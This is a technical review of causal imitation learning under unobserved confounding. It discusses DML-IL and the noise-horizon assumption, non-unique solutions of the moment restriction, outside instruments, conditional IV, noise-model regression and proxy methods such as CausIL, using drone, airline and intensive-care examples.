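Voting among instruments does not help either. The plurality rule, as Guo and colleagues describe it, assumes that the valid instruments outnumber any group of invalid ones that give the same wrong estimate. In the fading wind, the largest group is the distant states, which all give the same wrong estimate of -0.2.

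Shao and colleagues conclude that the horizon generally cannot be verified from data. They recommend these tests only as indirect checks, along with sensitivity analysis, and leave the choice of horizon to someone who knows the task. That person needs only an upper bound on it, because any state older than necessary is also valid.

### The effect of guessing too short a span

To test how much a wrong guess about the noise horizon matters, Shao and colleagues generated noise with a horizon of 10 and ran their algorithm, DML-IL, with assumed horizons from 1 to 10. The tasks were ticket pricing and a version of HalfCheetah with a varying target speed, each with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps. Rewards are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert without noise scores 1. Each disturbance was the average of ten successive random draws, so its correlation with earlier disturbances falls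 by 0.1 per step. The second column, calculated from that design, gives the correlation between the current disturbance and the newest one in the instrument. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Assumed horizon | Correlation with the current disturbance | Reward, HalfCheetah | Reward, ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0 | 0.718 (0.179) | 0.618 (0.036) |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.711 (0.119) | 0.597 (0.024) |
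| 8 | 0.2 | 0.721 (0.172) | 0.555 (0.033) |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.668 (0.160) | 0.480 (0.061) |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.690 (0.139) | 0.394 (0.068) |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 (0.199) | 0.324 (0.077) |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.324 (0.233) | 0.156 (0.096) |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.275 (0.164) | 0.108 (0.131) |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.108 (0.216) | 0.080 (0.147) |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.090 (0.308) | 0.066 (0.123) |

On HalfCheetah, the reward hardly changes as the assumed horizon falls to 6, then halves at 5. Shao and colleagues say the reward stays within 5 per cent of the baseline down to 6, but at 7 it is about 7 per cent below the baseline. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations. Shao and colleagues mention earlier findings that a slightly invalid instrument often does little harm until the violation passes some threshold, and the HalfCheetah results fit that pattern.

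In ticket pricing, by contrast, the reward falls steadily from the first step and is down by over a third at a horizon of 6. One likely reason is that the hidden costs cause about half of the state's variation in that task, whereas a running robot's state changes mostly because it is running. As in the earlier drone and interest-rate examples, the bias is smaller when something other than the disturbance moves the state.

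Using too recent a state causes even more error for the drone, which only the wind moves off target. If each shock lasts for ten actions, cloning learns a slope of -0.038 and the first valid state is nine steps back. The state eight steps back gives a slope of -0.384, which leaves a quarter of the cloning error, and the state seven steps back gives -0.297.

Shao and colleagues did not test the opposite mistake, a horizon that is too long. For the drone, each step beyond the first valid state halves the instrument's correlation with the present and doubles the random error. In a log of 20,000 steps, the size of theirs, the two mistakes would produce errors of about the same size. Using a state one step too recent would give a bias of 0.12, and using a state one step too old would give a standard error of 0.13. With ten times as much data, the standard error would fall to 0.04, but the bias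 would remain 0.12.

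## Experts who know more than the record shows, 2025 and 2026

The methods described so far assume that the learner can see everything the expert reacts to. Shao and colleagues drop this assumption. They divide the unrecorded variables into private knowledge, which only the expert has, and disturbances, which neither can see.

Their example is an airline whose staff set a profit margin on each ticket. The staff adjust the margin for seasonal demand and coming events, which they know about but which are missing from the data. The final price also includes fluctuating operating costs, which the staff do not know when they set the margin. A learner should copy the staff's response to a busy season but not the effect of fuel costs, although it sees only profits and prices. In the slides for their 2026 conference talk, Shao and colleagues make the same distinction in other cases. A drone may turn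 because of the wind, or because the pilot has a map of no-fly zones. A car may slow down because of a small hill, or because the driver has noticed a hazard.

With x_t for the expert's private knowledge, the recorded action is

a_t = π_E(s_t, x_t) + e_t

Both x_t and e_t may also affect the state directly, and x_t may change along the way.

### Why the learner needs both history and an instrument

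The learner cannot copy π_E itself, because it never sees x_t. The best it can do is estimate the expert's average intended action given the history h_t, which contains all the states and actions up to s_t:

π_h(h_t) = E[π_E(s_t, x_t) | h_t]

In the drone example, suppose the pilot steers towards a landing spot x that only the pilot knows. The spot is fixed during each flight but varies across flights, with mean zero and variance 3σ². The action is a_t = -0.5(s_t - x) + e_t, with the usual two-action shocks. In a long flight, the average of the old positions reveals x.

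An instrument alone does not solve this problem. If the policy depends only on s_t and the instrument is the previous position s_{t-1}, the ratio estimator gives -1.5σ²/(3σ² + 3σ²) = -0.25 instead of -0.5. This instrument is no longer valid because it also contains information about the landing spot, which affects the action directly.

History alone does not solve the problem either. A clone given both s_t and x learns -0.25(s_t - x), because the last gust still affects the action. But if the policy depends on the current position and the average of past positions, and the learner uses that average and s_{t-1} as instruments, the learner recovers -0.5(s_t - x).

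### Deriving the restriction

Averaging the recorded action over all moments with the same history gives

E[a_t | h_t] = π_h(h_t) + E[e_t | h_t]

The last term is the error of a clone that uses the history. To remove it, Shao and colleagues take a second average, this time holding fixed only the history up to k steps ago, h_{t-k}. Since h_{t-k} is part of h_t, averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging once:

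E[a_t | h_{t-k}] = E[π_h(h_t) | h_{t-k}] + E[e_t | h_{t-k}]

Here k is the noise horizon, the separation at which disturbances become independent. If e_t is independent of everything up to step t-k, the last term is zero, which leaves

E[a_t - π_h(h_t) | h_{t-k}] = 0

The paper's formal assumption covers only disturbances exactly k steps apart, but the derivation requires e_t to be independent of the whole earlier history.

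### How DML-IL works

DML-IL searches for a policy that satisfies this restriction, in three steps:

1. Train a roll-out model on the log to predict what follows h_{t-k}. The model is a neural network that outputs a mixture of five normal distributions.
2. Start from a recorded h_{t-k} and use the model to generate a continuation up to the present, ĥ_t, and an action, â_t.
3. Train a policy network to predict â_t from ĥ_t with the smallest squared error.

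A second version adds cross-fitting. It divides the recorded flights into groups and trains a separate roll-out model for each group, using only the flights in the other groups. Without cross-fitting, a flexible model could memorize the gusts in its training flights and bring the confounding back into the third step. Cross-fitting comes from double machine learning, a technique for two-stage estimation. *Learning Decision Policies with Instrumental Variables through Double Machine Learning* (Shao, Soleymani and colleagues, 2024) had applied that technique to problems with outside instruments.

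The learner needs generated histories because the same gusts affected both the recorded continuation and the recorded action. Shao and colleagues instead say that the recorded continuation is not a draw from the distribution of possible continuations, but it is one. The pseudocode does not specify whether ĥ_t and â_t come from the same roll-out. If they do, an accurate model reproduces the connection the gusts created, and the third step just clones the expert again.

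To break the connection, the learner has to generate the history and the action in separate roll-outs from the same h_{t-k}, or pair a generated history with the recorded action. It also has to average the policy's actions over many generated histories before squaring the error, as in DeepIV. Shao's thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, describes a general solver that meets both requirements by minimizing the average of

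(E[a_t | h_{t-k}] - E[π(h_t) | h_{t-k}])²

with separate estimates of the two terms. The thesis presents DML-IL as an application of this solver, but its pseudocode for DML-IL has the simpler squared error from step 3.

### More than one policy satisfies the restriction

Shao and colleagues state that their assumptions "yield point identification of the history-dependent policy", which means that unlimited data would determine π_h uniquely. That claim does not hold without further restrictions on the policy, according to the following test, which does not come from their paper or any other published source.

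The derivation shows that π_h satisfies the restriction, but not that it is the only policy to do so. Take any function g(h_t) and subtract its average given h_{t-k}. The remainder,

g(h_t) - E[g(h_t) | h_{t-k}]

averages zero at every value of h_{t-k}. A policy that depends on h_t can include this remainder, because h_{t-k} is part of h_t. Adding it to π_h therefore gives another solution.

One of these other solutions is the history-based clone, E[a_t | h_t]. By the same two-stage averaging,

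E[a_t - E[a_t | h_t] | h_{t-k}] = E[a_t | h_{t-k}] - E[a_t | h_{t-k}] = 0

So the restriction does not rule out the very policy that DML-IL is supposed to improve on, however much data there is.

The original drone, with no private landing spot, shows how different the solutions can be. Let the policy be αs_t + βs_{t-1}, with s_{t-1} as the instrument. Given s_{t-1}, the current position averages 0.75s_{t-1} and the recorded action averages -0.375s_{t-1}, so the restriction is

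0.75α + β = -0.375

This is one equation with two unknowns. All the policies in this table satisfy it exactly:

| Policy | Weight on current position (α) | Weight on previous position (β) | Typical deviation in the same wind (pilot = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot's rule | -0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Regression with history and action from the same roll-out | 0.071 | -0.429 | 1.57 |
| Regression with history and action from separate roll-outs | 0 | -0.375 | 1.46 |
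| Correct loss, smallest sum of squared weights | -0.18 | -0.24 | 1.25 |
| Another exact solution | 1 | -1.125 | Grows without limit |

The second policy in the table is the clone, and the third ignores the current position. When the history and the action come from separate roll-outs, they share only the old state, so plain regression uses only that state to predict the action. The correct loss is zero for every policy in the table, including the last, which would crash the drone, so the result depends on something else, such as a penalty on large weights.

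A better algorithm would not solve this problem. Imagine a second pilot who sees every gust and deliberately goes along with it. For this pilot, the push is private knowledge and there is no disturbance at all:

a_t = -0.5s_t + x_t

If x_t follows the same pattern as the wind, the two pilots produce identical logs. Both cases satisfy the paper's assumptions about additive noise and the noise horizon, but the learner should recover -0.5s_t for the first pilot and the history-based clone for the second. Nobody can tell from the log which policy is right without assuming something about how private knowledge differs from a disturbance.

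Neither the paper nor the thesis proves that the solution is unique. Both check that h_{t-k} meets the three conditions for an instrument, and the paper adds that a valid instrument satisfies the identifiability conditions of double machine learning. But the drone's previous position is a valid instrument, and the solution is still not unique. The thesis's chapter on the general solver assumes that any change in the policy's parameters affects the restriction, but for the drone, raising α by 1 and lowering β by 0.75 leaves the restriction unchanged.

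The earlier algorithms avoid this difficulty by leaving the instrument out of the function they estimate. In the airline example of Hartford and colleagues, fuel cost is not an input to the function that predicts sales from price. Customer type and time of year can be used both in that function and alongside the instrument, as long as fuel cost still varies separately from them. In DML-IL, all of h_{t-k} is part of the policy's input, which leaves no separate variable to act as the instrument. The same is true in the experiments, where the roll-out network starts from three states and the policy network receives those three along with the k states that follow.

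### Restrictions that could make the solution unique

The simplest restriction is to make the policy depend only on the current state. This sets β to zero in the drone example, so α has to be -0.5. But such a policy cannot infer anything about the expert's private knowledge from the past.

Another option is to let the policy use only states more recent than the instrument, but this may not be enough. Suppose the drone's policy uses s_t and s_{t-1}, and the instrument is the history up to s_{t-2}. Given that history, the expected value of s_t is always half the expected value of s_{t-1}. There is again one equation for two weights, so the completeness condition fails. For the instrument to be valid, the recent states would also have to contain all the information about x_t that is in the older history.

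A more promising restriction is to let old history enter the policy only through a summary of the expert's private knowledge. In the landing-spot example, the policy would be αs_t + βx, with x estimated from the average of the old positions. Given x and s_{t-1}, the current position averages x + 0.75(s_{t-1} - x) and the action averages -0.375(s_{t-1} - x). The restriction now gives two equations:

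0.75α = -0.375 and α + β = 0

The only solution is α = -0.5 and β = 0.5, which is the pilot's rule. The previous position can act as an instrument because it predicts the current position even when the landing spot is known, and the policy doesn't use it directly.

This works because the landing spot stays the same while the gusts change. If private knowledge changed as fast as the wind, no summary of the old history would capture it. The airline would need a similar argument, for example that seasons last much longer than fluctuations in cost. It would also have to find something in the old records that still predicts current profit once the season is known.

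A general preference for smooth functions or small weights does not replace such an argument, because the solution it singles out may not be the expert's, as the fourth row of the table shows.

### The bound on lost reward

Shao and colleagues bound the expected reward that the learner loses over T steps:

J(π_E) - J(π) ≤ T²(cκε + 2δ)

The first term is the 2022 bound, where c depends on the noise, κ is the ill-posedness (ν in their notation) and ε is the projected error. The new term, 2δ, accounts for expert knowledge that cannot be inferred from the history, so more data cannot reduce it. δ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the distribution of x_t and the distribution of its average given the history, E[x_t | h_t]. If the history fully determines x_t, δ can be zero, and the bound reduces to the one from 2022.

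δ can be large even when the history is informative. Let x_t be 1 if there is a no-fly zone ahead and 0 if there is not, and suppose the history always allows the learner to be 90 per cent sure which is the case. Then E[x_t | h_t] is always 0.9 or 0.1, while x_t is always 1 or 0. The two distributions have no value in common, so δ is 1, its maximum. The bound is then at least 2T², although the total rewards of two flights can differ by at most 2T if each step's reward is between -1 and 1. On a 500-step task like those in the paper, the bound is informative only if δ is below 0.002.

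The definition of κ causes a further problem because its ratio measures true error as the distance from π_E. If π_h is a candidate and the history does not reveal everything the expert knew, π_h has zero projected error but still differs from π_E. κ is then infinite, and the bound gives no guarantee. Excluding π_h from the candidates could keep κ finite, but then the learner could not find the policy it is looking for.

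In its chapter on the general solver, the thesis measures the distance from the solution of the restriction instead of from the expert, but the chapter on DML-IL goes back to measuring from π_E. Using the general solver's definition here would solve this particular problem, since the distance would be measured from π_h, and δ already covers the gap between π_h and π_E. Even then, κ would be infinite if the candidates included the history-based clone, which also has a projected error of zero. The bound therefore needs the same kind of restriction on the policy as the identification claim.

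The proof has the same gap as the 2022 proof, because it leaves out the part of the disturbance that carries over to later actions.

### The experiments

Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on ticket pricing and on three simulated robots, Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They varied the noise horizon from 1 to 20 and again used 40 demonstrations of 500 steps. They compared DML-IL with cloning from the current state, cloning from the history, and a version of ResiduIL that used h_{t-k} as the instrument but whose policy depended only on the current state.

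In the pricing task, the hidden season is an average of about 30 successive random draws, so it changes slowly. The hidden costs add noise to the price with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the largest margin the expert can set. In the equations that define the task, prices have no effect on later profits. The task therefore tests whether a learner can separate margins from costs, but not whether its mistakes build up over time.

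The robots had to run at a target speed that varied over time. The expert could see this speed, but it was not recorded in the log. The researchers rescaled the recorded position using the target speed so that the learner had a way to infer the speed. A real log may not contain such a clue.

DML-IL earned the highest reward of the imitators on all four tasks. ResiduIL also reduced the effect of the noise, but it earned less because its policy had no information about the season or the target speed. In ticket pricing, both cloned policies performed about as badly as a random policy, and their errors in copying the expert's actions were orders of magnitude larger than DML-IL's. Cloning from the history did no better than cloning from the current state, which fits the argument that history does not help unless the learner also deals with the disturbance.

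These results show that DML-IL often finds a useful policy even though the restriction allows many bad ones. In the tests with wrong horizons, its reward depended heavily on the assumed horizon, so it was not just returning the history-based clone. Something in the training must favour good solutions, perhaps the network's tendency to learn smooth functions, but the paper does not investigate the cause. One check would be to train several networks from different starting weights and see whether they reach the same loss with different policies.

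DML-IL did worse as the noise horizon grew, and at a horizon of 20 in ticket pricing it did only about as well as ResiduIL. Shao and colleagues explain that the history from 20 steps ago contains little information about the current season. But the policy also receives the 20 most recent states, and the profits in those states depend on the season. A policy close to π_h would use these recent states. The explanation fits better if the learned policy relies mainly on the old states, as plain regression with separate roll-outs would.

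### Other solvers for the same restriction

Shao and colleagues also tried to solve the restriction with two existing instrumental variable algorithms, DFIV and DeepGMM. DFIV alternates between training two interdependent networks. DeepGMM trains two networks against each other, much as ResiduIL does. In ticket pricing, DFIV did better than ResiduIL, but DeepGMM performed poorly. Both failed on Ant, where their actions were only slightly closer to the expert's than the clones' actions were.

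Shao and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the large number of state and action variables and to unstable training. They add that when the instrument is weak, an unstable algorithm may settle far from the true solution. They conclude that the results can be sensitive to the solver and its settings, and that double machine learning is more robust.

The lack of a unique solution could also explain the differences. Several solvers could reach zero projected error and still return different policies, some close to the clone. ResiduIL's results are consistent with this explanation, since its similar game reduced the effect of the noise on Ant with a policy that depended only on the current state. Running DeepGMM with the same kind of policy would help show whether its failure came from unstable training or from including the instrument in the policy's input.

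## Other instruments and methods that need no past-state instrument, 2022 to 2026

The instrumental variable methods described so far need a state from before the current disturbance began. No such state exists in a wind that fades without ever stopping. *OrthoFormer* (2026), which uses a neural network's earlier hidden states as instruments, has the same problem.

A learner can avoid the problem if it has a recorded variable from outside the system, a good model of the noise, or a rough measurement of the disturbance.

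### Outside instruments

An outside instrument for imitation has to move the state without being related to the disturbance. Suppose a test crew fits the drone with a small thruster. A random number generator decides how hard it fires at each step, and the log records the resulting push d_t separately from the heading:

s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + d_t

The latest push, d_{t-1}, meets the three conditions for an instrument:

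- Independence: the random number generator does not respond to the wind.
- Exclusion: the pilot sees only the drone's position, so the push affects the action only by moving the drone.
- Relevance: the push changes the position.

The push d_{t-1} has covariance Var(d) with the position and K Var(d) with the action, so dividing the second by the first gives K, which is -0.5, however long the wind lasts. In the slowly fading wind (ρ = 0.8), using the oldest past states as instruments gave an estimate of -0.2. The pushes don't have to be large. If their standard deviation is half that of the wind, their correlation with the position is 0.27, and the first-stage F is about 78 for a log of 1,000 steps. For a nonlinear policy, ResiduIL could use d_{t-1} in place of the previous state.

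The thruster would not be a valid instrument if the crew fired it only in calm weather, which would violate independence, or if the pilot heard it and steered against the push before the drone had moved, which would violate exclusion. Many natural candidates also violate exclusion. A hill changes a car's speed, for example, but the driver can see the hill and react before the speed changes.

Randomizing the drone's starting position is an easier alternative. A random starting position is unrelated to the wind, even if the wind has been blowing all day. But the starting position's covariance with the drone's current position halves at every step, so it helps only with the first few actions of each flight.

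Whether a variable qualifies as an instrument also depends on what is being estimated. Fuel prices can serve as an instrument for estimating the effect of ticket prices on sales, as in the work of Shao and colleagues, but they are part of the disturbance for a learner trained to copy the staff's profit margins.

### Instruments with a memory

The random pushes are independent from one step to the next, but most recorded series are not. Thams and colleagues analyze the case where the instrument and the outcome each depend on their own past.

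Suppose each push keeps a fraction φ of the previous one, and the pilot changes heading gradually, so that part of the last action carries over:

a_t = K s_t + m a_{t-1} + e_t

Write C for the covariance of d_{t-1} with a_t, and D for its covariance with s_t. Then

C = K D + m Cov(d_{t-1}, a_{t-1})

The new part of d_{t-1} comes too late to affect a_{t-1}, so only the part left over from d_{t-2} contributes to the last covariance, which is therefore φC. The ratio estimator returns

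C / D = K / (1 - mφ)

Thams and colleagues prove the same formula for their model. With m = 0.5 and φ = 0.8, the learned slope is -0.83 instead of -0.5. Either kind of memory alone causes no bias.

They offer two remedies. One, conditional IV, holds the instrument's previous value fixed. The learner regresses the action, the position and d_{t-1} on d_{t-2}, then applies the ratio estimator to the residuals. The residual of d_{t-1} contains only what was new at time t-1, which cannot have affected the previous action, so the ratio is K again.

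Nuisance IV adds the previous action to the equation as a second input and uses both d_{t-1} and d_{t-2} as instruments, which gives two equations for K and m. Thams and colleagues call the previous action a nuisance because they want only the effect of the first input. An imitator of a gradual pilot also needs m, so this version is the more useful of the two for imitation.

Holding the previous position and action fixed, but not the previous push, creates a new bias. Among moments when the drone had reached the same position, those with a weaker earlier push must have had a stronger wind. The pushes are therefore related to the wind among these moments, although the two are unrelated in the full log. If the previous push is also held fixed, adding the previous position and action does no harm, and in simulations by Thams and colleagues it made the largest errors less common.

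Past values of one instrument can replace several instruments. An ordinary regression with three confounded inputs needs at least three instruments, but Thams and colleagues prove that three lags of a single series are usually enough. They are not enough when the instrument does not affect the inputs in sufficiently different ways, for example because two of the inputs fade at exactly the same rate. More recent values worked better across 1,000 randomly generated systems, where two lags of three instruments usually gave a smaller error than six lags of one, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

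Other work on time series also conditions on the past. *Identifying Elasticities in Autocorrelated Time Series Using Causal Mechanism Graphs* (2024) uses conditional IV to estimate how quantities respond to prices. *When are time series predictions causal?* (2026) extends the idea to nonlinear systems and requires the instrument to be valid only given the recorded past. *Semiparametric Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects from Observational Time Series* (2026) allows adjustment for past outcomes, treatments and instruments, but not for anything that happens after the treatment, because that adjustment could block the effect under study.

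### Instruments for the effect of an action

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximize a reward, also uses outside instruments, but for a different purpose. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022) study how actions affect rewards and later states when an unrecorded confounder affects all three. Their instrument therefore has to shift the action, whereas an imitator's instrument has to shift the state. Their instrument must also be unrelated to the confounder among cases with the same state, and must affect rewards and later states only through the action. They also assume that the confounder does not change how strongly the action responds to the instrument.

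Fu and colleagues also assume that, given the current state, the confounder is unrelated to earlier states, actions and confounders, which rules out persistent wind. They need this assumption so that the recorded process depends on its past only through the current state, which lets them work out long-run rewards from short recordings.

Their method also looks for a different policy, the one with the highest reward, which may be far from what the expert did, and it needs a record of the rewards. If a pilot always flies a little too low, a reward-maximizing learner should correct the habit, whereas an imitator should copy it.

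An example in *Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the two problems differ. The recorded action is the sum of two parts, only one of which is related to the unrecorded influence on the reward. The other part, together with the state, can serve as the instrument. For the drone, that other part would be the position of the pilot's stick, which an imitator could copy without any instrument.

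### Modelling the noise

If the wind follows a known pattern, the learner can subtract the predictable part of it. Suppose again that e_t = ρe_{t-1} + u_t, where u_t is a new shock. The previous disturbance is the part of the previous action that the pilot's rule does not explain, e_{t-1} = a_{t-1} - K s_{t-1}. Substituting this into the action equation gives

a_t = K s_t + ρa_{t-1} - ρK s_{t-1} + u_t

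The new shock has not yet moved the drone, so it is unrelated to the other terms on the right-hand side. Ordinary regression of the action on the current position, the previous action and the previous position should therefore give K as the weight on the current position.

In the original drone example it cannot, because s_t = s_{t-1} + a_{t-1} exactly. The three inputs contain only two separate pieces of information, and the equation reduces to

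a_t = (K + ρ)a_{t-1} + K(1 - ρ)s_{t-1} + u_t

No test can tell apart the logs of a pilot with K = -0.5 in a wind with ρ = 0.8 and a pilot with K = -0.2 in a wind with ρ = 0.5. Both pilots give weights of 0.3 and -0.1.

Independent process noise separates them. Let small jolts w_t, which do not enter the logged heading, also move the drone:

s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t + w_t

Now the regression returns weights of -0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 for the first pilot. The weight on the current position depends only on the part of that position that the other two inputs do not predict, which is the latest jolt. The jolts serve the same purpose as the thruster, but nobody has to record them.

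If the jolts have half the standard deviation of the wind, the regression gives K a standard error of about 0.04 in a log of 1,000 steps. Recorded pushes of the same size would give 0.06 with the ratio estimator, which does not remove the predictable part of the wind. With jolts a tenth as large, the standard error from the regression rises to 0.38, which makes the estimate useless. Errors in the recorded position are also a problem because they can easily be larger than small jolts.

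For a curved policy, the same idea gives a loss that needs neither a simulator nor an adversary:

(a_t - π(s_t) - ρ[a_{t-1} - π(s_{t-1})])²

The learner fits π and ρ together and then uses only π to fly.

### When the noise model is wrong

The method needs a correct noise model, so that only new noise remains after the regression. If the remaining error still contains part of the previous period's noise, it is correlated with the previous outcome, which is one of the inputs, and ordinary regression is inconsistent (Pollock, *Introductory Econometrics*).

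If the jolts are independent of the wind and of one another, the weight on the drone's current position is right even when the wind does not fade as the model assumes. The other weights are then wrong, but the learner discards them. The weight on the current position is also right when the jolts are persistent, provided the wind model is right.

The method fails when both parts are wrong. Suppose each shock lasts for exactly two actions, as in the running example, while the jolts are a slow drift that keeps 0.8 of its value at each step and has the same variance as a single shock. The regression then gives a slope of -0.36, almost exactly what cloning gives. The previous position is still a valid instrument and gives -0.5.

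The timing of the shock also matters. In the ticket-pricing task of Shao and colleagues, a cost shock changes the state and the action in the same step. If half of each new gust moved the drone before the pilot acted, the slope in the fading-wind example would be about 0.03 instead of -0.5, so the learner would make no correction.

Economists met this problem long ago, in models where several variables affect one another within the same period. Fair (1970), in *The Estimation of Simultaneous Equation Models with Lagged Endogenous Variables*, combined a model of fading errors with instruments and derived which variables have to be among the instruments. For the drone, the thruster's push could supply the outside variation, but the first stage would also have to include the previous action and position. To see why, replace s_t with its fitted value ŝ_t:

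a_t = K ŝ_t + ρa_{t-1} - ρK s_{t-1} + [u_t + K(s_t - ŝ_t)]

The bracketed term must be uncorrelated with a_{t-1} and s_{t-1}, which the first stage guarantees only if it uses both to predict s_t.

Control engineers also rely on a noise model when they identify a machine under feedback. The direct approach fits models of the machine and its noise together by minimizing the error in predicting the next output. *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (Ljung and Forssell, 1999) shows how to set up the noise model to avoid the bias that feedback can cause.

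### Why the past action must not fly the drone

The noise model uses the previous action to account for the wind in the log. A clone with the same inputs learns the same three weights, but it still uses all of them when it flies. The weight of 0.8 on the previous action makes the clone repeat its own actions, which is one cause of the failures seen in driving policies.

If a single gust pushes the drone in otherwise still air, the clone treats the resulting heading as its previous action. It then adds 0.8 of the push to its next action and 0.64 to the one after, as though the wind were still blowing. When a real wind fades at this rate, the clone's copy of the push adds to the real one, and the combined disturbance has a standard deviation about 3.6 times that of the wind alone.

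The following figures are for the slowly fading wind, with independent jolts half as large as the wind:

| Policy | Mean squared error in predicting recorded actions (wind variance = 1) | Typical deviation from the target in the same wind (pilot = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's rule, -0.5 s_t | 1 | 1 |
| Clone that sees only the current position | 0.48 | 2.9 |
| Clone that also sees the previous action and position | 0.36 | 3.7 |

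Policies that predict the logged data more accurately fly worse. The first and last rows come from the same regression and differ only in whether the learner drops the terms that describe the wind.

### Noisy measurements as proxies

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) presents CausIL, a method that uses noisy measurements of the hidden variable. It is unrelated to the 2022 code of the same name. In the paper's model, the expert reacts to the recorded state S_t and to the hidden variable from one step earlier, U_{t-1}. The learner sees W_{t-1}, a noisy measurement of U_{t-1}.

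CausIL aims for the action the expert would choose most often if somebody set the state to s and the hidden variable kept its usual distribution in the population. It treats both the measurement and the previous state as proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about a hidden one. This requires several assumptions:

- The previous state affects the action only through the current state and the hidden variable.
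- The measurement errors are unrelated to the previous and current states.
- Once the hidden variable is known, nothing else confounds the state and the action.
- Every state can occur at every value of the hidden variable.
- The previous state and the measurement are informative enough to distinguish all the values of the hidden variable.

A small invented example shows how the estimator works. A doctor sees a patient with low blood pressure and gives more support only if the illness is severe, which the log does not record. Among these patients, 80 per cent are severely ill if their previous pressure was also low, and 60 per cent if it was normal. A test reads "severe" for 90 per cent of severely ill patients and 20 per cent of the others. The learner sees only these figures:

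| Previous pressure | Doctor gives more support | Test reads "severe" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 76% |
| Normal | 60% | 62% |

The two rows determine a straight line that converts test readings into treatment rates, with a slope of 1.43 and an intercept of -0.286. The test reads "severe" for 41 per cent of all patients in the hospital, which the line converts to a treatment rate of 30 per cent. This matches the true share of severely ill patients in the example, so the estimator has recovered how often the doctor would give more support if low pressure gave no information about severity.

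With more categories, the line becomes a matrix formula:

P(A | do(s)) = P(A | Z, s) P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ P(W)

Here Z is the previous state. For continuous variables, CausIL looks for a function h_a(W, S), called a bridge, that satisfies

E[1{A_t = a} - h_a(W_{t-1}, S_t) | S_{t-1}, S_t] = 0

where 1{A_t = a} is 1 if the expert took action a and 0 otherwise. It then averages h_a(W, s) over all the measurements in the log. This is another conditional moment restriction, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* likewise treats instruments and proxies as two cases of one problem. Bo and Ghassami solve it with a game similar to ResiduIL's, but they choose kernel functions for both players, which gives an exact solution without alternating training.

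### Whether the hidden variable should count

In the hospital example, CausIL would recommend no extra support for a patient with low pressure, since the estimated rate is only 30 per cent. Low pressure is a sign of severe illness, and the doctor rightly gave such patients extra support at least 60 per cent of the time. An ordinary clone would agree with the doctor more often in that hospital.

Bo and Ghassami prove that their target is the best rule based on the state alone if the hidden variable is drawn from the whole population regardless of the state, which is not how real patients arrive. The target's advantage is that it does not change if another hospital measures severity differently, or if pressure and severity become more or less closely related, as long as severe illness remains equally common. But a stable policy can still disagree with the expert, who in this case means to respond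 to the hidden variable.

The target suits a disturbance better. Suppose a gauge on the ground gives a noisy reading W of the previous wind, e_{t-1}. In the slowly fading wind, with no independent jolts, the restriction becomes

E[a_t - K s_t - bW | s_{t-1}, s_t] = 0

Its only solution is K = -0.5 and b = 0.8. With enough data, the gauge readings are therefore enough to distinguish the two pilots whose logs were otherwise identical, however noisy the readings are. A clone that takes the reading as another input does much worse. When the gauge errors are as large as the wind, its slope on position improves only from -0.07 to -0.11. The gauge has to stay on the ground, or at least have its readings corrected for the drone's motion, because an instrument that measured the air flowing past the drone would have errors related to the flight.

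### The intensive-care experiment

Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on the PhysioNet 2019 data, which contain hourly vital signs and laboratory results from intensive-care patients in several hospitals. The data do not include the doctors' treatment decisions, so the researchers simulated them. A fixed rule chose one of three levels of support based on the patient's vital signs and previous level of lactate, a substance in the blood that they used as a sign of severity. They hid the lactate level from the learner and simulated a noisy measurement of it.

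The researchers compared CausIL with two clones, one that saw only the vital signs and one that also saw the previous vital signs and the measurement. In one test, the new patients had lactate in the top 10 per cent and had been in intensive care for at least 12 hours. In another, they reversed the relation between lactate and the measurement. They report that CausIL had a lower error than the clones and stayed stable across training sizes. Both clones got worse with the sicker patients, and the clone that used the measurement got much worse when the relation was reversed. The paper gives the results only as curves.

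These tests are weaker evidence for the method than they seem. CausIL and the simpler clone both use only the current vital signs to make a decision, so a change in the measurement cannot affect either one. The test with sicker patients changes how common high lactate is, which is the one feature of the population that CausIL's target depends on. The stability argument therefore does not explain why CausIL did well there. If nothing changes between training and use, the simpler clone must do at least as well as CausIL on this measure of error, given enough data, because it picks the doctor's most common action for each set of vital signs. The simulated decisions also satisfied the assumptions by design. A stronger test would use real treatment decisions and a second hospital.

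### What each approach has to assume

| Approach | What the log must contain | What the user must assume | Slowly fading wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past state | A state from before the current disturbance began | The disturbance has a known maximum length, and the expert reacts only to the current state | Biased |
| Outside instrument | A variable that moves the state | It is unrelated to the disturbance, and the expert does not react to it directly | Works |
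| Noise model | The previous action and state, plus some movement that neither predicts | The noise follows the model, and a new shock does not affect the state before the action | Works |
| Proxies | A noisy measurement of the disturbance | The measurement errors are unrelated to the states, and the previous state is informative about the disturbance | Works |

Only the outside instrument lets the people collecting the data guarantee the independence condition, by drawing the pushes at random. The noise model is the easiest to try, because it runs on existing logs. If the slope it estimates differs clearly from the slope estimated with a past state as the instrument, at least one set of assumptions is wrong. In the two-action wind with a slow drift, for example, the slopes would be -0.36 and -0.5. The comparison does not show which slope to trust, but a few minutes of flight with random,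 recorded pushes could.
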